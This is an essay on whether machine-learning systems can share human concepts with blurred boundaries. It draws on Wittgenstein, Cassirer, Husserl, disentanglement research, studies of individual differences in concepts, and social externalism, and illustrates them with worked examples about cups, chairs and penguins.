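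The contrast between games and rituals shows what Kuhn's answer can do. Suppose the ritual prototype scores 0 for competition and 0.2 for fun, and we use the weights from the original corpus. A funeral, which is neither competitive nor fun, is 0.12 from the ritual prototype and 0.90 from the game prototype. Ring-a-ring-a-roses has fixed words and movements, like many rituals, but it is fun. It is 0.42 from the game prototype and 0.48 from the ritual prototype, so it narrowly counts as a game.

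A country walk has the same two values as ring-a-ring-a-roses, so it still counts as a game. The contrast with rituals excludes funerals from "game" but doesn't exclude walks. To exclude walks, the learner needs another neighbouring category, such as "outing", and a feature that separates outings from games.

"Sport" is even less help, because it overlaps with "game". Tennis is both, patience is a game but not a sport, and surfing is a sport but hardly a game. A classifier that had to choose one label for tennis would wrongly exclude it from the other category. There is also little separation between games and other activities. The ball games of ancient Mesoamerica, for example, had teams and rules but also religious significance.

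Rosch and Mervis had trouble finding contrasts for broad categories such as "vehicle". When they asked people what something might be if it wasn't a vehicle, some couldn't answer, and others gave inventive answers that no one else found reasonable. Narrower categories such as "chair" have clear contrasts. Rosch and Mervis didn't test "game", but it is similarly broad, so Kuhn's answer probably suits "cup" and "goose" better than "game".

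Even where it works, the contrast set may be contingent, as the French contrast between *bouteille* and *flacon* is.

### McGinn's objections

In *Against Family Resemblance*, the philosopher McGinn argues that there are no family resemblance concepts. He first points out that such concepts would all have something in common, namely that overlapping similarities hold them together, so the concept of a family resemblance concept would not itself be one. This refutes the claim that all concepts are family resemblance concepts, but as McGinn acknowledges, Wittgenstein never made that claim.

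McGinn also thinks the comparison with families is misleading, because people belong to a family through parentage, and strangers can look more alike than relatives do. A concept that covered everything resembling someone who resembles Winston Churchill would be useless. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but Boyd's property clusters avoid the problem because they require a mechanism that keeps the similarities together.

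McGinn's more direct objection is that games do have a common feature. He accepts the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game as a rule-governed activity whose players voluntarily use inefficient means to reach a goal. Golf fits this definition because golfers hit the ball with a club when they could more easily carry it to the hole. Hitting stones with a stick to clear land looks like golf but isn't a game, because someone clearing land has no reason to choose an inefficient method.

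This explains the difference better than a list of visible features. But it is hard to say what the goal of ring-a-ring-a-roses is, or what a more efficient way of reaching it would be. Suits's supporters could decide it isn't a game, but then they would be replacing the ordinary concept with a more precise one. Or they could interpret "goal" loosely enough to include it, but then the definition would have blurred edges too.

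McGinn's second option is that "game" may be impossible to define, as "line" and "colour" may be. What all games have in common would then be that they are games. Even if that is true, a learning system that has to classify an unfamiliar activity can't look up whether it is a game, so it still has to rely on other features.

### Having a concept without an exact boundary

Wittgenstein held that people's knowledge of what a game is consists in the explanations they could give, such as describing examples, showing how to make up other games by analogy and naming activities they would hardly count as games. None of these explanations requires an exact boundary, so by this standard two systems that differ only over borderline cases can both have the concept. The disagreement over the vessel at 1.7 doesn't show that either system lacks the concept of a cup.

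But Wittgenstein also says that if someone drew a sharp boundary around "game", their concept would be akin to his but not the same. He compares the two concepts to a sharp picture and a blurred one with similar patches of colour. The cup and bowl classifiers have sharp boundaries at 1.5 and 1.9, so their concepts are only akin to the ordinary one. A system that gave the vessel at 1.7 an even chance of being a cup might be closer to ordinary usage.

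Wittgenstein compares defining a vague concept to drawing a sharp picture that matches a blurred one. Several sharp pictures can match equally well, and if the colours in the blurred picture merge completely, a circle matches as well as a rectangle. He thinks that people who look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in this position. Two systems could therefore draw very different boundaries for an ethical or aesthetic concept without either being a worse match.

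*Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Penco, 2024) describes how early AI researchers took up some of these ideas. In 1974, Marvin Minsky used family resemblance to introduce frames, which are descriptions with default values. For example, a frame for a chair has four legs by default, and the program uses that value until it receives different information. Margaret Masterman, a former student of Wittgenstein's, looked for the meanings of words in the contexts where they appear. Researchers who followed her used statistics to find clusters of related words in large collections of text.

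Penco warns that machine learning systems may find clusters that don't match the way people classify things. People learn a language from far less text than these systems do, and they learn it alongside perception, emotion and physical interaction. A system might therefore classify familiar games as people do but apply the concept differently to new cases.

In one of Wittgenstein's examples, someone asks another person to teach the children a game, and that person teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker may object, even if they had never thought about dice before. Gambling with dice is a game, so the misunderstanding isn't about which activities the word covers. An AI system could classify every activity correctly and still make this mistake.

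One way to decide whether a system has a concept is to measure how often it agrees with people, but a simple percentage can mislead. Suppose people recognise 100 activities as games. One system misses ten borderline cases, while another misses football, chess and eight other well-known games. Both agree with people on 90 of the 100, but the second is much more likely to have a different concept. Weighting the activities by typicality would distinguish the two systems, though someone would still have to choose what score counts as having the concept.

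In *Family resemblance and semantics*, Fortis describes the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that young children group objects by features that may change from one pair to the next. Vygotsky didn't regard these groupings as true concepts, because the children didn't apply any feature consistently. An AI system that grouped things this way might classify many examples as people do, but only by luck.

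If having the same concept only requires a fixed amount of overlap, one system can also have the same concept as two others that don't have the same concept as each other. Suppose two systems have the same concept of a game if they agree on at least 80% of the activities that either counts as a game. System 1 counts activities 1 to 10, system 2 counts 2 to 11 and system 3 counts 3 to 12. Systems 1 and 2 overlap by 9/11, or 82%, and so do systems 2 and 3. But systems 1 and 3 overlap by only 8/12, or 67%. Kinship between concepts doesn't have this problem, because A can be akin to B and B to C without A being akin to C.

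Wittgenstein doesn't say how much overlap is enough, and his account gives no reason to expect a single answer. The phrase "having the concept of a game" may also have blurred edges, in which case people can draw a boundary for a particular purpose. A toy shop could accept a system that recognised every board game on its shelves but disagreed with the staff about poker, while a gambling regulator would need the system to be right about poker.

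## Variation: having a concept as knowing how its instances can differ

People who know what a chair is can usually predict which changes it would survive. A chair is still a chair after someone paints it or carries it into another room, but it becomes a stool if someone saws off the back. According to variation accounts, having a concept means having this kind of knowledge. A system could correctly classify every item on a list of familiar chairs without knowing which features a chair could lose, so its score on that list doesn't directly measure this knowledge.

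If this view is right, a learner can wrongly treat a feature as essential only because it never varied in the corpus. That would be a reason to prefer some corpora to others, even for a concept like "chair" that has no hidden essence.

### From lists of features to rules

Otsuka sorts theories of concepts into four approaches and matches each to a branch of mathematics that machine learning uses.

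| Approach | What a concept is | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | the features that remain after ignoring differences | hierarchies, with "mammal" above "dog" and "whale" |
| Similarity | a cluster of things that resemble one another | distances in a space |
| Function | a rule for how features can combine | surfaces within a space |
| Invariance | what stays the same under certain changes | groups of transformations |

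Prototype theory takes the similarity approach, while variation accounts take the functional or the invariance approach. Variation accounts began with an objection to the idea that we form concepts by ignoring differences between things. Ignoring the differences between cherries and raw meat produces a concept of red, juicy, edible things that seems pointless. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Hermann Lotze thought the mistake was to treat a concept as a sum of features, S = a + b + c. He proposed S = F(a, b, c), where F is a rule that makes the features depend on one another.

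Otsuka illustrates this with animals. Every animal has some way of moving, breathing and reproducing, but not every combination is possible. An animal that flies, for example, will usually have lungs rather than gills. Someone who knows which features go together can infer one from another and rule out combinations they have never thought about.

Ernst Cassirer, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, developed the idea in *Substance and Function* (1910). One of his models was a mathematical sequence. The numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 have no obvious feature in common, but the rule n² connects them and produces the next member. Matherne points out in *Cassirer's Psychology of Relations* that Cassirer said his concern was with "the validity of certain relations" and not with what goes on in people's minds.

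In 1944 Cassirer applied the mathematics of transformations to perception. He held that recognising a thing involves grasping "the possibilities of transformation which it contains within itself". Someone who sees a face expects it to look different from the side and still be the same face.

### Concepts as surfaces

Chairs can illustrate the difference between Lotze's sum and his function. In an invented corpus of children's and adults' chairs, seat heights range from 25 to 45 cm, and the top of the back is always twice as high as the seat, so it ranges from 50 to 90 cm. A learner that records the two ranges separately will accept a seat at 45 cm with a back that ends at 50 cm, which is practically a stool, while a learner that has found the relation between the two heights will reject it.

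Each of these chairs has two measurements, but only one can vary freely, so the chairs all lie on a line on a graph of seat height against back height. Many machine learning researchers think that real data are similar. According to the manifold hypothesis, as Otsuka describes it, data with many measurements lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, because most combinations of values never occur. For example, nearly all ways of setting the pixels in a million-pixel image look like static rather than a photograph.

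One type of autoencoder can learn such a surface. It compresses a list of numbers into a shorter one and then tries to rebuild the original, whereas the sparse autoencoders described earlier produce a longer list. For the invented chairs, the encoder could reduce each chair to a single number *t*, and the decoder could turn *t* back into a seat at *t* and a back at 2*t*. The decoder would then reproduce every chair in the corpus exactly. For the object with a seat at 45 cm and a back at 50 cm, its closest possible output would be 29 cm and 58 cm, an error of about 18 cm. The error shows how badly an object fits the rule, but someone still has to decide how much error to allow.

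A variational autoencoder also adds small random changes to the short code during training, so that neighbouring codes produce similar results. Researchers can then move gradually between two codes and watch one instance turn into another. In an example Otsuka discusses, a face with glasses becomes a face without them, and the images in between are also faces.

Prototype categories based on straight-line distance include every point directly between two members, but a curved surface may not. Suppose the instances of a concept lie on the circle x² + y² = 1. The midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is not on the circle, so staying on the circle means following the arc, whose midpoint is about (0.71, 0.71). Similarly, averaging images of a face turned left and a face turned right pixel by pixel produces something like a double exposure, whereas a model that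 has learned the surface could produce a face looking straight ahead.

The surface still depends on the corpus. Some nineteenth-century prayer chairs have a low seat and a tall back, so a learner that required the two-to-one relation would reject them.

### Invariance and convolutional networks

The invariance approach describes the changes directly. If *g* is a change to an item *x*, and *f* is the function that turns items into representations, then *f* is invariant when

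f(g(x)) = f(x)

for every item and every permitted change. A system that identifies people from photographs should give the same answer when somebody turns their head. A system that reports which way the head is facing should give a different one. It needs equivariance, which means that

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

where g′ is the change in the representation that corresponds to *g*.

Convolutional neural networks, which became the standard image classifiers in the 2010s, have some invariance built in. Their basic operations work even on a row of five pixels, such as 0 1 1 0 0, where the 1s form a dark bar two pixels wide.

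1. Convolution applies the same small calculation at every position. Adding each pair of neighbours and subtracting 1 gives 0, 1, 0, −1.
2. Rectification replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives 0, 1, 0, 0.
3. Pooling keeps only the largest number, which is 1.

If the bar moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0 0 1 1 0. The rectified result becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, so it also moves one place, which is equivariance. The pooled result is still 1, which is invariance. Two separate dark pixels, 0 1 0 1 0, give 0 after pooling, so the network can distinguish them from a bar. Real networks learn the small calculations from data, pool over small neighbourhoods and repeat the process through many layers.

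In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Buckner argues that these networks perform a kind of abstraction that empiricist philosophers had struggled to explain. John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked the passage because nobody can picture such a triangle. Buckner suggests that the general idea could be a region in a space of representations, rather than a picture, and that each particular triangle has its own place in that region.

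It is hard to get all the triangles, or all the cats, into one region. The pixels of a cat seen from the front may be more like those of a dog seen from the front than those of the same cat seen from behind. Computer vision researchers call differences in position, size and angle "nuisance variation", because they make members of almost every category harder to recognize. Buckner cites a comparison of the categories to sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. Each layer of the network unfolds the ball a little, until a simple boundary can separate the cats from the dogs.

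Buckner doesn't think perfect invariance is possible for categories like "chair", because their membership is too graded. He asks only for tolerance, meaning that the network should represent chairs as more similar to one another than to other things.

There is also a mathematical reason to settle for tolerance. In the standard theory, the permitted changes form a group, so combining two permitted changes always gives another permitted change. A handwritten 6 turned by 10 degrees is still a 6, but 18 such turns make it a 9. A 10-degree rotation can therefore leave most 6s as 6s, but not every 6. Concepts with blurred edges have the same problem. Making a cup 1% wider hardly ever turns it into a bowl, but doing it a hundred times would.

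### A corpus of four-legged chairs

The variation account is most useful to a defender of objectivity when one corpus contains more variety than another. A simple learner could record the range of each feature among the chairs it has seen and count as a chair anything that falls within every range. A narrow corpus contains only dining chairs, which all have four legs, a back and a seat 42 to 50 cm high. A wide corpus contains the same chairs, plus pedestal chairs with one central leg and office chairs with five legs.

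| Object | Legs | Seat height | Back | After narrow corpus | After wide corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining chair | 4 | 45 cm | yes | chair | chair |
| Pedestal chair | 1 | 46 cm | yes | not a chair | chair |
| Office chair | 5 | 48 cm | yes | not a chair | chair |
| Hanging chair | 0 | 44 cm | yes | not a chair | not a chair |
| Bar stool | 4 | 75 cm | no | not a chair | not a chair |

After training on the narrow corpus, the learner rejects pedestal chairs because it has never seen one. Its data included no one-legged seat labelled "not a chair". A single correctly labelled pedestal chair will correct this, and no number of extra dining chairs would then make the learner require four legs again. This asymmetry is a reason to rank the wide corpus above the narrow one. The wide corpus has limitations too, as the hanging chair shows, but a further example could correct them in the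 same way.

The narrow boundary depends on the learner as well as the corpus. A different learner might look for features that separate chairs from stools. If all the stools in its corpus also had four legs, it would give the number of legs no weight and would accept the first pedestal chair it saw.

More variety isn't always an improvement either. If somebody mislabels one bar stool as a chair, the range of seat heights will extend to 75 cm, a back will become optional, and this learner will never correct the error. A doll's house chair would lower the minimum height instead. The wide corpus is better only if the extra items really are chairs, and the variation account doesn't explain what makes them chairs.

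### Varying an example in the imagination

A learner that could imagine the chairs missing from its corpus might not need a wider one. The philosopher Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, proposed a method like this. Wolf explains in *Husserl on the Overlap of Pure and Empirical Concepts* that it starts from a single example, real or imagined, such as a C sharp played on a violin. The thinker then imagines the same note on a piano or an oboe. The instrument can change, so it isn't part of what a C sharp is. Whatever stays the same, however far the thinker varies the example, belongs to the concept.

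Husserl contrasted the resulting "pure" concepts with empirical ones, which people form by comparing things they have come across. The instances of an empirical concept are alike to varying degrees, and the concept remains tied to the actual world. In a pure concept, exactly the same thing is present in every variation. By this standard, a classifier trained on photographs of chairs has at most an empirical concept.

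Networks can produce new variations, however. Buckner suggests that a system could run its transformations in reverse, turning an abstract category back into particular examples. But the training corpus limits which examples it can produce. An autoencoder trained on the invented corpus can only produce chairs whose backs are twice as high as their seats, because it has no other rule to follow.

Some of Husserl's critics say much the same about people. Aldea (2016), in *Phenomenology as Critique*, asks what guides the first few variations. One example can't show which changes to try, and the thinker doesn't yet know the essence, which the variations are meant to find. Aldea answers that types guide them. Types are expectations built up through earlier experience and shared with other people. For example, seeing a large brown dog in a park brings to mind what dogs are like and what else a dog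 could be. A person's types therefore affect which variations seem conceivable to them, and types have a history. Aldea still thinks the method can succeed if philosophers also examine where their concepts came from.

Another phenomenologist, Rochus Sowa, treats variation as a way of testing claims. Someone proposes that all chairs have legs, and others look for a counterexample. Aldea objects that this departs from Husserl and ignores the influence of inherited concepts, but Sowa's approach fits machine learning well. A photograph of a hanging chair refutes the claim whether or not anyone could have imagined such a chair. A large corpus can therefore supply counterexamples that people fail to imagine, provided they agree that the thing in the photograph is a chair.

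### Which features vary separately

Knowing how chairs can vary seems to involve knowing which features can change independently. Otsuka gives the example of a representation in which changing the length of someone's hair also changes its colour. Researchers call such a representation entangled, and many have tried to train networks to produce disentangled ones without labels.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without inductive biases. A simple case shows why. Imagine that a factory varies the width and back height of its chairs independently, each following the same bell curve. Let *w* and *h* be a chair's distance from the average width and height, in standard deviations. Now define

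u = (w + h) / √2 and v = (w − h) / √2.

These two quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A second factory that set *u* and *v* independently would produce the same chairs in the same proportions, so nobody could tell from unlabelled chairs, however many they had, which factory made them. Yet a representation that is disentangled for one factory is entangled for the other. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) states the general result that a change in one dimension of the first description changes every dimension of the second.

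The choice of factors can affect where a boundary falls, even when two learners have seen the same chairs. Suppose both accept any chair whose factors are all within 2 standard deviations of the average, but one uses *w* and *h* and the other uses *u* and *v*. A chair that is 1.9 standard deviations above average in both width and height has a *u* of about 2.7, so the first learner accepts it and the second rejects it. A chair of average height that is 2.7 standard deviations above average in width has a *u* and *v* of about 1.9 each, so the first learner rejects it and the second accepts it.

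The theorem covers arbitrary ways of generating data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) allows that real data may have a structure that biases could exploit, if they suit both the model and the data. In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues found no apparent way to identify the well-disentangled models without supervision. Disentanglement also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks.

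Supervision is possible without labeling every chair. A video of someone raising a chair's back without changing its width would be evidence that height can vary by itself. Datasets that show things changing may therefore be more informative about variation than larger collections of still pictures.

### The regress objection

Husserl also attacked the idea that people could get general concepts by noticing similarities. Lopes (2023) applies this argument to convolutional networks in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, accepting Buckner's account of how they work.

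1. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another.
2. To group things by colour and not by shape, a system needs something that distinguishes these respects.
3. If the system has only similarities to work with, the respect must consist in a further similarity, between this resemblance and earlier ones.
4. That similarity also holds in some respect, so the same problem arises again, without end.

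Husserl thought that only something identical in all the cases, such as the colour red itself, could stop the regress. Lopes concludes that a network trained on similarities can represent things as triangle-like but not as triangles. He proposes adding a second system, based on Fodor's theory that people think in a language-like code of mental symbols. Experience with enough triangle-like things would activate a symbol for the property of being a triangle.

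The objection seems stronger against an explanation of what similarity is than against a working network. The five-pixel network performs the same calculation each time, so it doesn't have to compare its current calculation with earlier ones to determine what it is measuring. The equation for invariance also requires identical outputs, not just similar ones. Lopes could reply that networks trained on real chairs don't satisfy the equation exactly, and that Buckner asks only for tolerance.

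Lopes acknowledges that theorists could accept the regress and stop requiring concepts to have exactly the same content on every occasion, but he thinks these theorists couldn't explain how concepts combine in logical reasoning. Even if his second system is necessary for logic, it may not help determine a concept's boundaries. A symbol for triangles can stand for a property that geometry defines, but it is much less clear which property a symbol for chairs would stand for, and whether hanging chairs have it.

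### Who decides which changes are permitted

If a concept has an essence, nobody has to decide which changes an instance can undergo and still be an instance, because the essence determines this. A chlorine atom is still chlorine after gaining two neutrons but not after gaining a proton, regardless of what is in a learner's corpus.

Designers decide some of the changes that an image classifier should ignore. They build in tolerance of shifts because moving a camera slightly doesn't alter what is in front of it. They may also add mirror images to the training data, which is harmless for chairs but turns a "b" into a "d", a problem that someone who knows the alphabet has to notice. Which changes matter can also depend on the question. The turn of a head should be ignored when identifying a person, but not when reporting where they are looking.

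A trained network's invariances show which changes leave its answers the same, but not which changes should. For example, some networks give a different answer when an image is altered too slightly for people to see, even though it still shows the same thing. Buckner doesn't claim that convolutional networks have concepts in the sense associated with Frege, which requires agreement between people and objective standards of correctness.

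For chairs and cups, the standard has to come mainly from usage and purpose, so the variation account helps with only some disagreements. If classifier A learned from a tea shop's catalogue, it may reject the vessel with a ratio of 1.7 because it never saw a wide soup cup. B's corpus can correct that error, and A's examples of narrower bowls might correct errors in B. Together, the catalogues could show that a vessel with that ratio can be either a cup or a bowl, and that the classifiers need another feature, such as a handle, to distinguish them.

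But if both corpora contain the same vessels and the annotators follow different customs, A has enough examples. Its annotators stop calling vessels cups at a smaller width than B's do, and more pictures labelled by either custom would only confirm the difference.

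## Whether two minds can share a concept and disagree about its boundary

When one group of annotators calls the vessel at 1.7 a cup and another calls it a bowl, they may share the concept of a cup but disagree about what it applies to, in which case one group could be wrong. Or they may use the same word for two slightly different concepts. Then both groups could be right, as an American and a British speaker can be when they use "pants" for different garments.

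A model that draws the boundary of "cup" differently from most people may be mistaken about cups, or it may be correctly using another concept. A boundary is objective only if a learner can get it wrong, so a defender of objectivity needs a way to tell these cases apart. People who speak the same language also draw boundaries in different places, and research on how much they differ gives a baseline for judging models.

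### How much people differ

*Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019) describes how Labov varied the height and width of objects and asked people to call each one a cup or a bowl. People mostly agreed about objects with extreme proportions and disagreed more about those in between. The two invented classifiers show the same pattern, giving the same label at 1.0 and 2.6 but different labels at 1.7.

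People may have to learn that some concepts have vague boundaries. *Cups and glasses* (2008) starts from the hypothesis that children first give "cup" a sharp boundary based on one or two visible features, and only later learn that it is vague.

Some disagreement about borderline cases could be guesswork by people who have no firm view. Researchers can check this by asking the same people again. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) reviews studies from the 1980s that did so. When students twice ranked activities by how typical they were as sports, for example, each student's two rankings correlated at about 0.8, while rankings from different students correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6. So people seem to have their own stable versions of common concepts.

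In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count these versions. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each person one target, either one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians.

1. Each person answered 36 questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Every question appeared twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time.
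2. A program sorted people with the same target into clusters, so that members of a cluster gave similar answers. It allowed for unreliable answers and preferred fewer clusters. Before seeing any data, it gave ten people a 1 in 10 chance of all belonging to one cluster, and a chance of less than 1 in 3 million of each having a cluster to themselves.
3. The researchers then estimated how many clusters the sample had missed, using a method that ecologists use to count species.

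The basic version of the ecologists' formula is

Ŝ = S + ((n − 1) / n) · f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of clusters found among n people, f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If 100 people formed eight clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be 8 + 0.99 × 16 / 4, or about 12. Many one-person clusters suggest that a larger sample would contain more.

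Marti and colleagues concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning. The chance that two random people shared a variant ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. Most people didn't notice these differences, and they tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with their answer, whether hardly anyone did or 80% did.

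### What these studies count as a different concept

Participants in this experiment never had to judge whether something was a penguin. Someone who thinks penguins are more like whales and someone who thinks they are more like chickens could still identify the same birds as penguins. Philosophers often call the beliefs and associations that go with a concept a conception, and the clusters are most naturally read as different conceptions. Marti and colleagues note that on some theories, a word's meaning depends on the features people connect with it. On those theories, people with different conceptions can have different concepts.

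The 2019 study came closer to testing boundaries because its 104 participants answered questions chosen to divide them, such as whether dusk is day or night and whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. The program found about five variants per word, or about seven without its bias toward fewer clusters. The studies used different words and different numbers of questions and people, so the smaller number of variants in this one doesn't show that people agree more about boundaries than about similarities.

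A count like this also depends on how large a difference has to be before it matters. Martí and colleagues give the example of two people whose typical blues have wavelengths of 470 and 480 nanometres. It isn't clear whether these people have different concepts of blue. The program counts concepts by weighing simplicity against fit, which is a reasonable way to summarise data but doesn't show when somebody has made a mistake.

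Asking people for definitions doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who thinks exertion is essential to sport should presumably find wrestling a more typical sport than snooker. Hampton and Alessia Passanisi tested this by having students rate the examples and features of six categories. Pairs of students who agreed about the features were no more likely than other pairs to agree about the examples. Random answering can't explain this, because pairs who gave similar ratings on either task tended to do so again on that task a week or two later.

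A follow-up with sports and fish put the two tasks side by side. The correlation rose to 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, compared with 0.16 when the researchers matched one category's features with the other's examples. Telling students to base one judgement on the other didn't raise the correlation, which fell to 0.03 for sports.

A later experiment, in which people listed their own properties for a category and then chose its members from a set of pictures, found a clearer link between the two. Comparing pairs of people again showed no link, but the properties a person listed predicted that person's choices better than they predicted other people's. If models are at all like people in this respect, asking a chatbot to define "cup" may be a poor way to find out which vessels it calls cups.

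### Identical or similar concepts

Suppose a model trained on carelessly labelled picture books recognises all penguins but also calls puffins penguins. Whether it is wrong about puffins or right about some wider category depends on what it takes to share a concept.

On the strictest view, two minds share a concept only if their concepts have identical content. Hampton describes an argument for this view from the philosopher Georges Rey. If a zookeeper and the model used "penguin" with different meanings, no evidence about puffins could settle their dispute, because they would be talking about different things.

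This account of sharing doesn't explain what gives a concept its content. If the content comes entirely from how the system applies the word, the model has a concept of penguins-or-puffins and applies it correctly to puffins. But then no application could be a mistake, since a model that took a distant bin bag for a penguin would have a concept that included distant bin bags.

Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, object to the related view that two thinkers share a concept only if they understand it in matching ways. They argue that people can keep track of one topic while their opinions about it vary enormously. Someone could even deny that Emmanuel Macron is president of France and still be talking about Macron. If sharing a concept required a close match, the results on animals would also mean that many pairs of English speakers don't share the concept of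 a penguin.

On a looser view, two minds share a concept if their versions of it are similar enough. There are about 18 species of penguin and three of puffin, so the picture-book model's category overlaps with the zookeeper's by 18/21, or about 86%. That may be enough for them to share the concept, although any cut-off faces the problem with chains of overlapping concepts described earlier.

But similarity is symmetrical, so the figure of 86% gives us no reason to call either the zookeeper's category or the model's wrong. To say that the model has made a mistake, we need some further reason to treat the zookeeper's category as the standard.

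### Deferring to a community

Social externalism gives a reason to think that two minds can share a concept and disagree about its boundary. On this view, which Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed in the 1970s, the content of a person's concept depends partly on what the associated word means in their community. In Burge's best-known example, a patient suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so he is wrong. He means whatever doctors mean by "arthritis" and would accept their correction, so he isn't correctly using a private concept that covers thighs.

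The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that chatbots could share people's concepts in this way.

1. What a system represents depends on its function. A medical chatbot has to keep track of a patient's rash to give good advice, so it needs to represent the rash as well as the word.
2. The system must be able to recombine its representations. If it can represent a swollen ankle and a red arm, it should also be able to represent a red ankle.
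3. Words can then connect its concepts to those of the community. Suppose the chatbot calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a tattoo, and changes how it uses the word when the user corrects it. It has deferred to human usage, which is a reason to think that it had the concept of a tattoo and misapplied it.

Butlin treats a chatbot's lack of experience, such as never having felt a headache or seen a rash, as another form of incomplete understanding. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, still understood English. Butlin excludes GPT-3, an early language model, because its only function was to continue text. Developers now also train chatbots to carry out tasks for users, which makes them better candidates by his criterion.

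Whether a system has concepts depends partly on the definition. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, points out that a narrow definition might require only the ability to recombine representations, while a more demanding one could also require working memory and control of attention. Butlin's second step is close to the narrow definition.

The third step is less secure for some systems. A chatbot may accept a correction and then repeat the mistake in its next conversation, so its deference is limited. The cup and bowl classifiers can't be corrected without being retrained. Their designers may want them to follow ordinary usage, but that standard comes from the designers' aims, not from anything the classifiers do.

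If the picture-book model defers to English speakers, and they defer to biologists, it is wrong about puffins. The answer is less clear when communities use a word differently. Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* describes workshops that the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer ran for economists and climate scientists. The economists considered a risk quantifiable by definition, while the climate scientists used the word for harmful consequences of climate change, including some that nobody can quantify. A model trained on economists' reports could therefore use "risk" correctly by the economists' definition but incorrectly by the climate scientists'.

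### Aiming at the same topic

Schroeter and Schroeter think that sharing a concept starts with a person taking their own thoughts to be about a single topic. Someone who wonders about Macron's height and then about his marriage doesn't need to work out that both thoughts concern the same man. Likewise, when people hear someone else say "Macron", they automatically connect the remark with what they already believe about him. Chains of these connections link speakers across a community and over time, forming what the Schroeters call a representational tradition.

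An interpreter works out what the members of a tradition are talking about by identifying the interests that have sustained the tradition and then looking for whatever best serves those interests. With free will, for example, the main interest might be explaining what causes people's actions or deciding when to blame people, and the two could lead to different boundaries. Any or all of the tradition's members can be wrong about what they are talking about.

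On this account, the picture-book model can share the concept of a penguin and be wrong about puffins. Its use of the word comes from human books, its understanding isn't wildly different from people's, and people have long used the word to keep track of a particular kind of bird. It is unclear, though, whether a model can take itself to have a topic in the relevant sense. It may automatically treat two uses of "penguin" as being about the same birds, but the Schroeters describe sameness of topic as something that appears to a thinker's conscious attention.

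Sometimes a tradition of using a word has to be divided. In Gareth Evans's example, "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. People who call the island Madagascar today aren't making his mistake. The Schroeters would assign the early and late uses to different concepts, though they accept that some uses in between may not clearly belong to either.

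"Penguin" has a similar history. Sailors in the North Atlantic once used it for the great auk, an extinct, flightless relative of the puffin. A model trained on their logbooks might count great auks as penguins. Its category would be about as close to the modern one as the picture-book model's, but it is more plausible that this model has a different concept, because it would be following an established usage. The size of a departure from ordinary usage therefore doesn't show whether the departure is a mistake.

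### Separate concepts that track the same thing

The philosopher Ruth Millikan denies that two people ever have literally the same concept. In her view, each person has their own concepts, and we group different people's concepts together, much as we might say that two neighbours have the same car.

This doesn't rule out mistakes, because Millikan also thinks that a concept's content depends on what its owner uses it to track. Someone can track curlews partly by relying on a friend who recognises their call. If the picture-book model's concept has the function of tracking penguins, the model makes a mistake when it applies the concept to a puffin, whether or not anyone else has the same concept.

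It is hard to decide what the model's function is. Its developers may have wanted it to recognise penguins, but its training rewarded it for matching the labels in the books, including the careless ones. If its function is to track whatever the books call penguins, it hasn't made a mistake. So this account gives the defender of objectivity a standard only if the function comes from something other than those labels.

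### Mistakes about cups

Penguins are an easy case because biologists can say what a penguin is. The vessel at 1.7 is a harder case. Even in accounts that allow for mistakes, whether someone is mistaken depends on further conditions.

| Account | Do systems trained on A and B share the concept of a cup? | Could either be wrong about the vessel at 1.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical content, set by each system's own use | no | no |
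| Sufficient similarity | yes, if they overlap enough | no, they only differ |
| Social externalism | yes, if they defer to the same community | yes, if that community has a settled usage |
| Shared tradition | yes, if their uses are connected and not too different | yes, if the interests behind "cup" favour one answer |
| Separate concepts | no, but we may classify their concepts together | yes, if both have the function of tracking the same things |

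Labov's results suggest that English speakers have no settled usage for vessels in the middle. An interest in drinking might favour calling this one a cup, and an interest in shape might favour calling it a bowl, but it is hard to see how either interest could fix an exact ratio as the boundary. Both systems could therefore share the concept and disagree about this vessel without either being wrong. A system that called a dinner plate a cup would still be mistaken on any account that allows mistakes about cups.

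Sceptics about objective boundaries also have to assume that systems can share concepts, because differences between the systems' boundaries threaten objectivity only if the boundaries belong to the same concept. The different boundaries of "cup" and "mug", for example, don't show that either is arbitrary. But if something other than the boundary makes the concept the same, such as deference to the same experts or an attempt to track the same birds, it may also make one boundary better than the other.

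The similarity account lets the sceptic reply that two systems can share a concept because their versions of it overlap, even without a common standard. But it can't explain why Burge's patient is wrong. On that account alone, his doctor could tell him only that other people use "arthritis" differently. The account also makes some discoveries hard to describe. Astronomers who stopped counting the Sun as a planet thought they had learned something about the Sun and the planets, not merely adopted a category that overlapped with the old one.

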